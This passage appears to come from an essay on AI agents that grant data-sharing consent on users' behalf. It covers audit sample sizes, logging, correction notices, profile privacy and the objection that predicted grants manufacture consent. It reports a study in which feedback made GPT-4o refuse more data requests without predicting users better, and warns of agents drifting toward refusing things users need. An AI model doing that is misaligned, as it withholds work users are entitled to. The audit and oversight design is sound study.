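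To do better, the auditor first chooses how often to be wrong. A common choice is a 5 per cent chance of failing an agent whose true rate is 5 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance of passing one whose true rate is 10 per cent. These correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.84 from the normal distribution, and the standard approximation for the sample size is:

n = (1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90))² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 150

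The auditor needs to sample about 150 grants at each level of sensitivity, and more if the promised error rate is lower. For the sensitive request in the example, granting was worthwhile only if fewer than 2 per cent of grants were wrong, and distinguishing a 2 per cent error rate from 4 per cent takes about 390 grants. Comparing two versions of an agent, with error rates of 5 and 10 per cent, takes roughly 435 grants from each because both rates are uncertain. This figure allows for a difference in either direction.

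Few users would want to answer 150 questions about cookie banners, so the auditor has to pool decisions from many users. The most efficient design takes one decision from each of 150 people. Ten decisions from each of 15 people would give the auditor less information, since an agent that misjudges someone once is likely to misjudge her again. With ten decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same person, the required number of decisions rises from 150 to about 285. Errors did cluster by user in Wu and colleagues' data, where 37.2 per cent of users had no wrong grants and the errors were concentrated among the rest. The auditor should therefore also report the results for the worst-served users.

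An audit can test the user's attention as well as the agent's judgment. If users agree in advance, the auditor could occasionally insert a mock request that breaks one of their own rules, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command, and make sure that no data is sent if they approve it. The auditor can then use the share of users who approve to estimate e and judge whether asking still works.

For each decision, the agent should log whether it applied a rule, predicted an answer or asked. It should also log the wording of any rule as it stood that day, the values of p, G, R and k, and the model version. An auditor can then tell whether a wrong grant came from a bad prediction or from a G set too low. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9 per cent of practitioners wanted lasting records like these, but 42.1 per cent said they sometimes stopped reading an agent's reasoning early or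 skipped it. The full log is therefore mainly useful to auditors, and the user needs something much shorter.

### Correcting mistakes

The agent should notify the user of every grant it based on a prediction. A weekly list is enough for minor grants, but notice of anything more serious has to arrive while she can still act on it. Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. A countdown could also let her stop a disclosure, provided it runs before the data is sent. For example, an agent could hold back the hotel's marketing permission until the evening, but it could not delay its answer to a banner that blocks the page.

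The user should be able to make the agent withdraw consent from every recipient in its log with one reply to the notice. If she ignores the notices for months, the agent should stop using predictions to grant requests, since she may have stopped paying attention or lost the capacity to decide.

The agent must then work out what her correction means. She may object to one hotel, to all hotels, or only to the timing. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from ruling out a whole approach, and that they not treat repeated approvals as a settled preference. When she corrects it, the agent could ask "just this time, or always?" It could also give less weight to approvals that came at the end of a long run of prompts.

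Feedback does not necessarily make an agent more accurate. Groschupp and colleagues simulated feedback by showing GPT-4o eight of each user's own decisions. Wrong grants fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, but wrong refusals rose by 7 to 8 points, and overall agreement dropped slightly. The model became more cautious with users' data but no better at predicting their decisions. That may be preferable for medical records, but an agent that learns this way could gradually start refusing things its user needs, which is another reason to audit refusals.

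The record of her preferences is itself sensitive. Freiberger points out that a privacy profile, combined with browsing habits, could reveal a user's values and worries. Refusals can reveal as much as grants, since someone who blocks every request for her pharmacy payments probably has a reason. Companies could also use the record against her. A lender that knew she would share her transactions for a one-point discount in her interest rate would have no reason to offer two. The agent must therefore never disclose its estimates of p, G or R to the party making the request.

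Freiberger recommends storing the profile on the user's own device and keeping only general patterns instead of detailed histories. But an auditor needs the details. As a compromise, the device could keep the full log for a few months, draw the audit sample from it, and send the auditor only the type of request, the agent's answer and the user's answer. It could then delete the individual decisions and keep the rules she has confirmed.

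### Whether the rule manufactures consent

Critics could object that this procedure produces consent that nobody gave. The agent calculates that the user would probably agree and ticks the box, and the company receives what looks exactly like the user's permission. The mathematics makes this worse, because it makes a guess look rigorous and lets a provider produce millions of such permissions by changing one number.

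The usual reply is that clicking without reading does this already, both on cookie banners and, according to a managing director of State Bank of India, when customers share their financial data. A prediction that takes account of her past choices may well be closer to what she wants than a reflex tap on "Accept".

Comparing an agent's consent with that of a person who clicks without reading is a weak defence of the agent's consent. It shows that many existing consents are poor, and a poor consent does not become good because software can imitate it. The person has at least acted herself and can be asked to take some responsibility for it. The comparison is more useful as a warning against assuming that sending every request back to the user would restore real consent.

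The objection is also limited to grants based on predictions. When the agent follows a precise rule or passes on the user's answer, the choice is hers, and when it refuses, it creates no consent. The agent can label predicted grants as predictions so that no company can present them as her own decisions. Where the law requires the decision to be hers, as European data protection law probably does, the designer should remove predicted grants from the options, so that the agent compares only refusing and asking. In the minor example it would then ask, at a cost of 2 instead of 0.5.

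That would mean many more questions if most requests resembled the example, but most cookie banners don't. The site usually works just as well after a refusal, so R is close to zero and refusing is the best answer even when the user would not have minded saying yes.
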